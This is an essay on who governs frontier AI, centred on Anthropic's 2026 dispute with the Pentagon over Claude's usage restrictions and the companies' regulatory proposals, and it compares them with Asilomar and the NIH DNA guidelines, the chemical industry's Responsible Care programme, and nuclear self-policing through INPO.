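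Congress has been able to act on AI when enough members agreed. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, but it then passed no rules of its own. Politico reported that the industry's push for friendly federal legislation was also foundering. This suggests that deadlock kept Congress from passing rules more than any shared belief in light regulation did, since a Congress that agreed with the companies would have given them the national law they wanted.

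Competition with China gave legislators a reason not to regulate AI, and companies made that argument to them. In a 2025 letter to Newsom, OpenAI wrote that Chinese companies were unlikely to obey American state laws and would benefit if a "patchwork" of them slowed their American competitors. But the Chinese government controls which chatbots its own public can use, even while its companies compete with American ones. The argument is stronger against 50 conflicting state laws than against a single federal law.

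Amodei gives a better reason for legislators' delay. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 it was unclear what form the dangers would take or how to test for them, so a detailed law would probably have created useless paperwork and missed the real risks. Anthropic therefore supported laws that required disclosure, and began supporting binding rules only in 2026, after its Mythos model had shown what AI could do to computer security. On this account, ignorance did hold back regulation, but the companies shared it, so a government that had hired all of Anthropic's researchers in 2023 still would not have known what rules to write.

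Legislators who didn't know how to recognise a dangerous model had an excuse for not passing laws that needed technical detail, but they could still have protected whistleblowers or given the US testing centre a bigger budget.

### A government that wanted fewer limits

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is a harder test of these explanations, because the Pentagon had legal power, money and plenty of technical staff, and it wanted fewer limits on Anthropic's model Claude than the company did.

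American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic received a Top Secret clearance for its facilities after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine kills without a human decision. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these limits and could not see how the military used the model.

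In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic kept its restrictions on surveillance and autonomous killing but gave up most of its other restrictions. Amodei argued that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to cover, and that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing. He told officials that he deferred to their expertise in military operations, and that his proposals came from "our understanding of how these particular models behave".

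On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the limits. If it refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk, a term for suppliers who might spy on or sabotage the military, or declare it essential to national security and force it to comply. The two threats seemed to contradict each other. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth also banned defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

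Two courts have since reached different rulings under different laws. In California on 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it. She threw out one of the Pentagon's two designations, along with the ban on contractors, and found that Anthropic was entitled to an injunction against further enforcement. She left the Pentagon free to buy its AI elsewhere.

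On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. That designation rests on a 2018 procurement law with a broader definition of risk, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains. The majority held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions, and that the company's good intentions made no difference. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had aimed the law at deceptive and subversive acts and that it did not cover a contractor openly enforcing restrictions the government disliked.

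On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the Pentagon's head "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) wrote five weeks later that the full court would probably agree but had not yet decided. For now, only the second designation stands.

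A lack of experts explains little of this dispute, because the two sides were arguing about permission, but it does come up in the judges' reasoning. Anthropic said it had no remote switch to turn Claude off. The majority replied that Anthropic shapes each new version in training, and that the Pentagon could not keep using old versions for ever. Judge Neomi Rao had called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. A military that could inspect a model thoroughly would have less reason to worry about its supplier's intentions. But the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model, so that worry cannot explain why it singled out Anthropic.

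The episode is also the best evidence that conviction played a part. Anthropic told the court that the full penalties would cost it 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". No law required the two limits, and this customer did not want them. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief on Anthropic's side, according to the docket in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The refusal may have won the company admirers like these, but a company interested only in money would probably have signed.

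The government also needed what Anthropic had. Axios' *AI+ Government* reports that agencies were soon testing the company's Mythos model despite the dispute. In the same publication, Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, warns that regulating by contract gives a huge amount of power to the agency that negotiates it. Hegseth's demand would have turned one department's purchasing terms into national policy on autonomous weapons.

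### What the companies asked for in 2026

During 2026 the leading developers called for regulation more loudly than before, but they wanted different things. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compared the policy documents of five companies and found that the most important disagreement was over whether to slow down or stop frontier development.

| Company | Who would check the models | Whether the government could stop a release | Other requests |
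|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Independent evaluators, or a government agency | Yes, for four catastrophic risks | No federal override of state laws unless the federal law is at least as strong |
| OpenAI | The US testing centre, plus independent auditors | Not addressed | Matching state laws that lead to a national standard |
| Google | Established audit firms | No; developers would certify their own models to an industry-funded body under government supervision | Procedural protections for the companies under audit |
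| Microsoft (in 2023) | Outside testers, as part of a licensing scheme | Yes, by refusing a licence | Licences for data centres that train the models; emergency brakes for critical infrastructure |
| Meta | The government, using partly trained models and staff that companies would lend it | No; it rejects review before release | Cooperation with law enforcement |

OpenAI's policy chief openly uses the argument about expertise. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) writes that democratic governments, "not solely" the laboratories, should make the critical decisions about safety. He then asks states to leave highly technical reviews to federal experts and Congress to strengthen the US testing centre. He does not say that the centre should be able to stop a release. OpenAI would hand over some of the testing but keep the decision to release, as the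 weak version of the staffing explanation predicts.

Meta makes the most direct offer to relieve the shortage, which is to send its own engineers to the government while a model is still in training. Mark Zuckerberg also argues that delaying a release "even by a month" could cost the United States its lead. Under his plan, officials would learn a great deal but have very little power to act on what they learned.

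Anthropic (2026) goes furthest, asking in its June framework for a law that would make large developers hire an independent evaluator. The evaluator would see the uncensored version of the company's risk report and publish a review of it. A government agency could then fine the developer, bar it from further releases until it fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. To stop companies from shopping for a lenient evaluator, the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. Anthropic adds that ideally a government agency would be able to do the evaluation itself.

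The framework also lists ways to restrain the agency. One option would prevent it from acting on its own assessment of a risk and let it act only on specific violations, such as a missing report or an evaluator's finding that the danger was significant. Even a government with hundreds of good scientists would then have to wait for someone else to reach that conclusion. The clause is only an option, and after the Pentagon dispute Anthropic has reason to fear officials with too much discretion. Still, its inclusion shows that even the company keenest on regulation has considered limiting how public experts could use their expertise.

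### Whether private governance is a good thing

Some people would prefer private governance even if the government had all the experts it wanted. In *The Case for Private AI Governance*, published in The Regulatory Review, Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, argues that customers can leave a company whose rules they dislike, while people in other states cannot vote out the Californian legislators whose laws affect them. Companies also learn faster, he says, because a company like Google can try a policy on users around the world and change it without a formal consultation, whereas states often leave failed laws on the books. Frazier admits that this requires a healthy market and that some firms will hide what they find. He recommends "sandboxes", in which a state relaxes some legal penalties and companies share more information in return.

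His argument applies better to a chatbot's privacy settings than to frontier models, which only a few companies build. Someone whose hospital loses its computers to an AI-assisted attack also never chose an AI supplier.

Dean Ball, who doubts that governments can define AI safety well enough to regulate it, has a more developed plan. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that the government authorise several competing private bodies to certify developers. Joining would be voluntary, and a certified developer would get protection from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models. He thinks there are few enough frontier developers for the law to keep track of them without a massive increase in the state's own capacity.

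Hadfield and Freedman also want licensed private verifiers, so the two sides are closer than they sound, but they disagree about what the companies may decide. Hadfield and Freedman separate a technical deficit, the government's lack of knowledge, from a democratic one, which is that companies make choices about other people's safety without a public mandate. Private experts can supply the knowledge but not the mandate, because how much risk to accept in return for faster progress is not a technical question. Hadfield and Freedman also warn that self-regulation can weaken support for binding law by looking like accountability, which is close to what the factory owners described by Maxwell and colleagues hoped for.

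Under their scheme the government would set the outcomes and could take away a verifier's licence. A bill in Ohio would presume that a verified developer had taken reasonable care, but a victim could still prove otherwise in court. That seems safer than Ball's proposal, since a person injured by something the certifier missed would still have a claim.

If Hadfield and Freedman are right, a shortage of experts justifies hiring or licensing more of them, but doesn't give companies the authority to choose the limits. The Pentagon dispute makes this harder to accept, because the elected government wanted the limits removed. However, its "any lawful use" rule came from a memorandum that Hegseth issued in January 2026. Congress had not voted on that rule, and there had been no public vote on Amodei's two exceptions either.

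## Genetic engineering and chemicals: two voluntary systems

In July 1974 eleven American biologists asked their colleagues around the world to stop doing certain experiments, including some of the kind they did themselves. In 1989 American chemical companies adopted a shared code of conduct after a disaster damaged the whole industry's reputation. No law required either step. The biologists' rules worked fairly well in universities, while the chemical companies' code apparently did nothing to reduce pollution. The government had experts in both fields, so the two cases help test the idea that people govern their own technology because the state does not understand it.

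### A pause that the scientists called

Recombinant DNA is genetic material that researchers have joined from different sources, for example by putting a frog's gene into a bacterium. By 1973 several laboratories could do this. They mostly used *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut, so a strain carrying a harmful gene might have spread if it escaped. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had already postponed some of his work with genes from a tumour virus because he could not be certain his staff were safe, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

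Berg chaired the committee that wrote the letter *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974). The committee's members said they would defer two kinds of experiment and asked everyone else to do the same. One kind gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other attached DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The members admitted they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

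They also asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, to set up a committee to write guidelines. NIH had set it up by October, before the scientists held their own conference.

According to the National Library of Medicine, every laboratory observed the pause. It helped that the pause lasted only about seven months, that there were no commercial products to delay, and that the signatories included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, two of the field's leaders. A rival who ignored the letter would have had to explain himself to the people who reviewed his papers and grant applications.

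### Matching the barrier to the danger

The conference met in February 1975 at Asilomar, on the California coast. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, counts 155 participants, 21 of them from the news media. The organisers invited them all, and two federal agencies paid for the meeting. On the last day the participants voted by show of hands on each part of a draft statement. An overwhelming majority agreed that most of the research could resume if the experimenters took precautions.

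The main principle of the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* was that riskier experiments need stronger barriers. A barrier can be physical, such as a sealed room, or biological, such as the use of organisms too weak to survive outside the laboratory. For example, DNA from mammals and birds was more likely than DNA from cold-blooded animals to contain hidden viruses that could infect people, so experiments with it called for both a more secure room and a weakened bacterium. The participants thought a few experiments, including copying toxin genes, were too dangerous for any existing laboratory.

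NIH turned these ideas into detailed guidelines, which it issued in June 1976. They had four levels of physical containment.

| Level | What the laboratory needed |
|---|---|
| P1 | Standard practice for handling microbes |
| P2 | A few extra precautions, such as not creating a fine spray |
| P3 | Lower air pressure than outside, so that air leaks in and not out |
| P4 | Airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on the way out |

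The guidelines also set three levels of biological containment. The lowest, EK1, used the ordinary laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which rarely settles in the human bowel. EK2 required a strain so weakened that only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. EK3 also required feeding the strain to animals to confirm that it was safe. The guidelines gave each kind of permitted experiment both a physical and a biological containment level.

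The participants at Asilomar acknowledged that estimating the risks would be "difficult and intuitive at first" and wrote that the precautions should change as people learned more.

### Why the rules held

NIH paid for the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects, so it could enforce its guidelines without a new law. According to *Impacts of Applied Genetics*, a 1981 report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, the guidelines covered all recombinant DNA work at any institution that took NIH money for such work. If a laboratory broke them, NIH could stop funding the laboratory's project or every recombinant DNA project at the university. Other federal agencies soon required the researchers they funded to follow the same guidelines (Johnson, 1982, *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*).

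NIH could also call on people who understood the work. One researcher applied to use DNA from a species without mentioning that the species makes a potent nerve poison. A member of the advisory committee who knew the species pointed this out, which an official without that knowledge could not have done, and the committee turned the application down.

But the committee's first members were mostly molecular biologists, and none specialised in epidemiology or infectious disease, even though the committee was worried about epidemics. Another problem was that NIH's job was to promote research. Its director said publicly in 1980 that the agency should avoid becoming a regulator.

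Most of the checking was local. A biosafety committee at each university reviewed the riskier experiments, and at least a fifth of its members had to come from outside the university. A science writer who spent three months in a university laboratory in 1976 found sloppy procedures, and wrote that among younger researchers "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules". By 1981 officials knew of only three violations, none of which had endangered anyone. The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that the low number could mean either that scientists were obeying the rules or that nobody was catching those who broke them.

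NIH relaxed the guidelines as experience suggested that the early fears were exaggerated. By the end of 1980, researchers could do about 85 percent of permitted experiments at the lowest levels of containment. In July 1981, NIH exempted nearly all work with the standard strain of *E. coli*. That year David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, and a colleague proposed making the guidelines entirely voluntary. The committee considered the idea for months, then voted 17 to 3 for a version that stayed compulsory for institutions with NIH money.

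### Companies without grants

Private companies took no NIH money for this work, so the guidelines did not bind them. In March 1977 a committee of federal agencies concluded that existing laws could not cover all recombinant DNA research and recommended a new one. Congress held long hearings. Two major bills got through committee, but neither reached a vote of the full House or Senate.

NIH offered companies a voluntary version instead. A company could register its projects and ask for approval to grow more than 10 litres of engineered bacteria at once. To protect its trade secrets, it could first ask whether officials would have to publish a document, and withdraw it if they would. NIH had no penalty for a company that ignored the guidelines.

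In 1979 the advisory committee voted nine to six, with six abstentions, for compulsory rules, but the health secretary, Joseph Califano, kept the voluntary ones. Patricia King, a lawyer on the committee, called voluntary compliance "the worst of all possible worlds", because the committee was approving projects it had no power to control. The committee also did not always understand the projects. It began reviewing industrial applications in September 1979 but did not get its first expert on large-scale fermentation until January 1981.

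Most companies seem to have followed the NIH guidelines voluntarily. A company that ignored them and then hurt somebody would probably have lost in court, since a judge could treat the guidelines as the standard of reasonable care. Companies also wanted to avoid legislation, and drug manufacturers already took similar precautions to keep their products pure. The Office of Technology Assessment found no evidence that companies were breaking the guidelines, but NIH had inspected very few of their facilities, perhaps only one. The office also worried that newer firms, which had not lived through the years when legislation seemed inevitable, would take shortcuts.

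The federal government struggled with companies mostly because it lacked legal authority. Better experts would have helped it review fermentation tanks, but it still could not have ordered a company to change one.

### Cambridge makes the guidelines law

Cambridge, Massachusetts, had the legal authority but no experts of its own. In 1976 Harvard wanted to build a laboratory there for riskier experiments, and the city council held public hearings. According to the transcript in MIT's *Hypothetical Risk*, Mayor Alfred Vellucci told the university's scientists to "refrain from using the alphabet" because most people in the room, including him, did not know their abbreviations. The council then voted five to four for a three-month moratorium on experiments at the P3 and P4 levels, as Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported at the time.

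It also appointed seven residents to study the question. The group included a physician, a nun who worked as a nurse, and a clerk at a typewriter ribbon company, according to a 2026 retrospective in Cambridge Day. None of them had done biological research. They met twice a week for four months, heard both sides as a jury would, and agreed unanimously that the research should go ahead under the NIH guidelines with some additions.

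In February 1977, the Cambridge city council voted nine to nothing to pass the *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology*, which applied to all recombinant DNA experiments in the city, whoever funded them. Violators faced a fine of $200 a day, and the health commissioner could close their laboratories. The city banned the most dangerous experiments and required weakened bacteria for all work at the P3 containment level.

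The rules evidently did not keep companies out of Cambridge. Biogen opened its first American facility there in 1983, and 130 biotechnology companies now hold permits for biological research in the city. They had reasons to come regardless of the rules, since Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology are there.

Seven lay people could do this in four months because NIH had already written the technical guidelines. The city had to judge whether they were sensible and then give them legal force. American states have done something similar with AI safety frameworks, except that AI companies wrote the technical part.

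### What the scientists left out

The scientists at Asilomar discussed how to do the research safely, but not really whether to do it at all or whether people should ever alter human genes. Only one of the five subject areas on the programme dealt with ethics and law. The NIH committee that produced the first guidelines had just one member who was not a scientist. NIH's director later said the agency had been dealing with safety and not with possible uses on "higher forms of life, including man".

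The Office of Technology Assessment thought this mattered because scientists can estimate how likely an accident is but have no special qualification to decide whether the public should accept the risk. They may even be less suited than other people if the decision could restrict their own work. Hadfield and Freedman now draw a similar distinction between the technical and the democratic deficit in AI.

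The report also defended the scientists' approach on practical grounds, arguing that broader public involvement at the start would have slowed things down and that many biologists were so eager to begin that they might have stopped waiting. In December 1978 Califano added 14 members to the committee, six of them non-biologists, though it still dealt mostly with technical questions. The new members improved the committee, but by then the research had been under way for years and the public was commenting on a settled policy.

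### Borrowed levels

Anthropic's AI Safety Levels of 2023, which match precautions to danger, were modelled loosely on the four biosafety levels for laboratories. Federal agencies had worked out those levels by 1979, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. Anthropic sets and changes its own standards, whereas NIH, rather than the biologist, chose the level for an experiment that the guidelines already covered. From 1978, NIH also had to give the public at least 30 days to comment before a major change.

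The larger difference is who funds the work. A biologist who lost a federal grant might have had to close the laboratory, whereas AI developers get their money from investors and customers. The American government's closest equivalent to a grant in AI is a contract, and in 2026 the Pentagon used one to press Anthropic for fewer limits.

The biologists announced their pause in a letter that also asked a public agency to take over the rules. This is what one would expect if they meant to govern themselves only until the state was ready. OpenAI's founders also planned a public letter calling for regulation, but decided to get their laboratory running first.

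### The chemical industry after Bhopal

In December 1984 poisonous gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry, already low at 30 percent in 1980, fell to 14 percent by 1990. Polls found that most people did not distinguish between chemical companies, so a careful company could do little on its own to improve its reputation.

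The companies' trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded in October 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care. Canadian companies had started one a few years earlier, and by 2000 the chemical industries of 45 countries had their own versions, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop. Every member of the American association had to take part. The programme consisted of ten principles and six codes covering more than 100 management practices, from preventing pollution to talking with neighbours.

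The codes specified what a company had to organise but set no targets for the results. For example, a member had to have a programme for steadily reducing its waste but could choose how much to cut. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) points out that a firm could meet this requirement by using less paper in its offices. Each company graded its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the form. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes but had never done so. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Enforcement was weak partly because competition law limits how far companies may go in punishing one another.

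A lack of government expertise cannot explain Responsible Care, because the Environmental Protection Agency had been regulating chemical companies for almost two decades and employed many scientists. The association was founded in 1872 to protect its members from harmful regulation. One critic who read its confidential papers concluded that Responsible Care was a publicity effort to stave off new rules.

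### Did the members pollute less?

King and Lenox could test the programme because American plants above a certain size must report their releases of toxic chemicals to the government every year. They used the reports of 3,606 plants, belonging to about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996.

Some chemicals are far more poisonous than others, so King and Lenox gave each one a weight based on the smallest spill that federal rules treat as an emergency. That limit is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much. They then worked out what a plant of a given size and type would normally release, and scored each firm by how far its plants were above or below that.

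Members polluted more than other firms to begin with, even allowing for size and type of product, and they cleaned up more slowly. After 1990, non-members' emissions fell about 11 percentage points a year faster than before, while the members' rate hardly changed. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, but the faster decline came from firms outside the programme. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have directed outside pressure towards non-members.

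The finding that members improved more slowly is not very secure. When King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant, though few firms joined or left after 1990, so that test had little data to draw on. Members might also have reported their releases more honestly than other firms and so looked dirtier by comparison. King and Lenox were more confident that the programme had not helped.

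Comparing members with non-members is difficult because firms choose whether to join. The programme will look worse than it is if firms with the hardest pollution problems join to get help, and better than it is if firms join that were going to clean up anyway. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to account for this choice using data on 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001.

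Gamper-Rabindran and Finger estimated the effect of membership itself by using the fact that a whole company joins, while pollution happens at individual plants. Suppose Dow faces strong local pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey. That makes Dow more likely to join, which brings its Louisiana plant into the programme for reasons unrelated to Louisiana. The method works only if cleaning up in New Jersey doesn't also make it cheaper to clean up in Louisiana.

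One study found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4 percent a year, so the increase offset three to four years of that decline.

The exact figure deserves some caution because the main estimate in an earlier version of the study, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, could not be distinguished from zero. Its likely range ran from a 2 percent reduction to a 12 percent increase. That version covered 2,735 plants and measured pollution per employee. Neither version of the study, nor King and Lenox, found that members reduced their pollution more than other firms did. Studies of other voluntary programmes have been more favourable, and Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) describe a substantial academic dispute about whether such programmes work.

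Responsible Care did better on accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) studied 2,963 plants over the same years and found that members' safety improved. One likely reason is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant and everybody hears about it, while the neighbours breathe in most of the pollution and may never know its source. A voluntary code can help a company do what is already in its interest.

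### Why poor performers join

If nobody checks the members of a scheme, the firms with the worst records can have the most to gain from joining. Suppose membership costs $1 million a year in fees and paperwork, and the scheme's good name is worth $2 million to a clean company and $10 million to a dirty one, which faces protests and lawsuits. Both join, and the dirty company gains much more. If the scheme made members cut their pollution, and this cost the dirty company $20 million, it would stay out. Outsiders could then treat membership as some evidence that a company was clean.

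Economists call this adverse selection. A related problem, moral hazard, arises after a firm joins, when it can adopt the code on paper and skip the expensive parts. King and Lenox add that membership works as a kind of insurance. A company that has an accident can show that it was following accepted practice, so it has less to fear from critics and less reason to improve. This would explain how joining a programme to reduce pollution could increase it.

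A third problem is free riding. A firm that does nothing still benefits when other firms repair the industry's reputation. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses all three problems.

Some of the evidence doesn't fit the cynical reading. Large companies and those with well-known brands were also more likely to join, presumably because they had the most reputation to lose. King and Lenox found no sign that clean companies later left in disgust or that dirty ones rushed to join. They concluded that such a scheme probably needs informed outsiders who can impose penalties, as the nuclear industry's institute had in its federal regulator.

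### Certification

The association soon began to change the programme. In 2002, the industry responded to further research by Lenox, saying it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). From 2005, all participants had to get independent certification (*Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*). King later wrote, citing a federal report, that his work with Lenox had directly helped to improve the programme (Tuck School of Business, *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*).

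Certification made it harder for a company to join without following the codes, because a chief executive's signature was no longer enough. It did less to fix the vagueness of the original codes. Auditors examine how a company manages its risks, and a company with excellent procedures can still pollute heavily. The pollution studies cannot show how much certification helped, because their data end in 1996 and 2001.

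The voluntary AI commitments of 2023 and 2024 resemble Responsible Care before certification. The September 2026 accord at least starts with outside auditors, which the chemical industry took about 15 years to require. Adverse selection is less of a worry in AI, because most of the leading American developers signed and there are few others to compare them with, but moral hazard is a greater worry.

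AI most obviously lacks an equivalent of the chemical industry's pollution data. In 1986, after the Bhopal disaster, Congress required chemical plants to report their routine pollution every year, whether or not their owners had joined the industry's voluntary programme. Two professors could therefore show that the celebrated programme was not working, without asking the industry's permission. Researchers who checked the White House commitments could score only what the AI companies had chosen to disclose. California now requires AI developers to report critical safety incidents, but these should be rare, so a developer could go for years without filing a report.

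## Nuclear power and aircraft: self-policing with a regulator behind it

The American chemical companies graded their own progress. Nuclear utilities went much further and sent engineers into each other's plants. Aircraft manufacturers' employees check designs on the government's behalf. Both industries also have a federal regulator with its own engineers. The nuclear system has a good reputation, but the Boeing 737 MAX, which was approved under the aircraft system, crashed twice within five months and killed 346 people.

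### Inspectors from other plants

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost cooling water and partly melted. Later that year the companies that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) already licensed and inspected reactors and could shut them down, so the companies were not filling a gap left by the government. The NRC checks whether a plant meets federal rules, while INPO uses a higher standard that the industry helps to write.

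INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) describes how a team of 15 to 20 people, including staff borrowed from other utilities, inspects each plant about every two years. The team watches operators handle simulated emergencies and examines maintenance, radiation protection, training and how managers respond to problems. The company must answer each weakness with a specific plan, and the next team checks whether the plan worked. INPO also rates the plant from 1 (excellent) to 5 (safety margin substantially reduced) and gives the rating privately to the company's chief executive.

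In 2007 INPO had about 360 staff and a budget of $81.6 million, eight times what the US testing centre for AI receives today. Utilities lent it about a third of its technical staff, usually for 18 to 24 months, and sent more than 600 other people on short assignments in 2006. These people could recognise a badly run plant because they ran plants themselves, and they took what they had seen back to their employers. The American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026) reports that INPO now also collects operating data between visits, so a company can compare its reactors with the rest of the industry.

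INPO cannot fine anyone and relies first on embarrassment among chief executives, who meet several times a year and must attend a meeting about the plant evaluations, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). A chief executive can dismiss a regulator's criticism as bureaucratic, but that is harder to do in front of others who run reactors. Michael Morris, who ran American Electric Power, said he always knew what was going on at its Cook nuclear plant and knew less about two of its coal-fired units.

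If a company still resists, INPO's chief executive goes to the company's chief executive and then to its board. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the company. By 2007 it had never suspended a member, just as the chemical association had never expelled one, but INPO's threat was much more serious. Most of the utilities buy insurance from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer they jointly own, which reads INPO's reports and looks for anything that could make a plant uninsurable. A suspended company would struggle to get the insurance that federal rules require a reactor's owner to have, so INPO's strongest threat depends partly on a government rule.

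### Hostages of each other

The political scientist Joseph Rees explains in *Hostages of Each Other* why competing companies would accept self-policing. After Three Mile Island, the NRC stopped licensing new reactors for almost a year, including those whose owners had done nothing wrong. Each utility could see that an accident at another company's plant might close its own, so a careful company had a selfish reason to care how the worst company in the country trained its operators.

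Jack Devanney, a nuclear power advocate with a low opinion of the NRC's inspectors, puts more weight on liability. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if claims from an accident exceed the operator's own insurance, the owners of all the other reactors must contribute. Devanney calls this a "suicide pact". But in 1979 the law limited the contribution to $5 million per reactor for each accident, a small sum for a company that owned a nuclear plant, so the fear of losing the whole business to public anger was a much stronger reason to act.

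Chemical companies also shared a bad reputation, but their self-policing scheme did not reduce pollution. Nuclear companies had several advantages. Every operator joined INPO, so none could benefit without taking part. Most were also local monopolies in 1979, so a utility in Georgia lost nothing by teaching one in Michigan how to run a reactor. Above all, a serious accident at a nuclear plant, unlike most pollution, would be impossible to hide.

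### What happened at Peach Bottom

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania was a test of how much INPO could do by itself. In January 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, set out the history in a letter to a director of the plant's owner, the Philadelphia Electric Company. The company forwarded the letter to the NRC with a covering note, Austin (1988).

INPO's inspectors found clear signs of decline at the plant in December 1984 and told the company's top two executives. They returned early, in December 1985, gave the plant the lowest rating, 5, and called its standards "unacceptably low". Pate found the executives so defensive that he wrote them a special letter, then met them privately in April 1986. In October 1986 another team raised the rating to 4 but still blamed many of the plant's mishaps on poor supervision of the operators.

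The NRC had also noticed. In June 1986 it fined the company $200,000 for a series of operator errors and described the staff's attitude as complacent, according to a later NRC summary. The NRC's chairman met the company's chief executive in November to express concern. Neither body had yet forced the company to change or discovered how bad the night shifts were.

The company had hired six engineers from General Electric to make its operators more professional. The engineers found operators asleep on duty and told the company's managers. When that achieved nothing, they went to the NRC, which received the information on 24 March 1987. A week later the NRC ordered the one reactor then running to shut down within 36 hours. Its *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988) explains that the agency no longer had reasonable assurance that the plant would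 operate safely.

The company's own investigators heard worse stories in their interviews. Witnesses described one occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep, and others when operators played video games or fought with rubber bands and balls of paper. INPO asked to read the interviews, but the company refused until Pate argued that a safety organisation had a right to the facts. Managers at a member company who wanted to hide something could make even a basic INPO inquiry difficult.

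INPO was more useful in working out who was at fault. The company disciplined operators, supervisors and the plant manager, and told the NRC's commissioners in September 1987 that the problems lay mainly at the plant. The commissioners did not believe it. Their chairman, Lando Zech, gave the executives what a spokesman called the strongest "tongue-lashing" he had heard from Zech, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987). INPO had already told a committee of the company's board that head office was responsible and that the recovery plan would not last. Pate repeated the point in his letter and called the operators' behaviour "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". He observed that nobody at head office seemed to have been held accountable. The chairman and the president both left the company in 1988.

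Pate also asked the company to show his letter to the NRC, the plant's other owners and NEIL, the insurer. INPO normally kept its findings private, but after three years of private warnings he wanted the regulator to see them. NEIL does not seem to have helped much. It had been entitled to INPO's reports on the plant since November 1984, but Pate's chronology does not mention it acting on them.

In 1988 the NRC's staff proposed penalties for individual operators as well as the company (Stello 1988, *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company*). The commissioners allowed the plant to restart in 1989. By then the shutdown had cost Philadelphia Electric about $250 million, including its share of a $1.25 million fine, the largest the NRC had ever imposed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*. Nearly all of that loss came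 from not running the plant. INPO had diagnosed the trouble more than two years before the shutdown, but only the NRC could make the company lose so much money for ignoring it.

### Better plants and private ratings

American nuclear plants improved greatly after 1979. INPO reports that in the early 1980s a typical plant produced 63 percent of the electricity it could have produced at full power all year, and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007 the typical plant produced more than 91 percent, and most plants had no automatic shutdowns. Workers' radiation doses and the rate of industrial accidents had each fallen to about a seventh of their earlier level.

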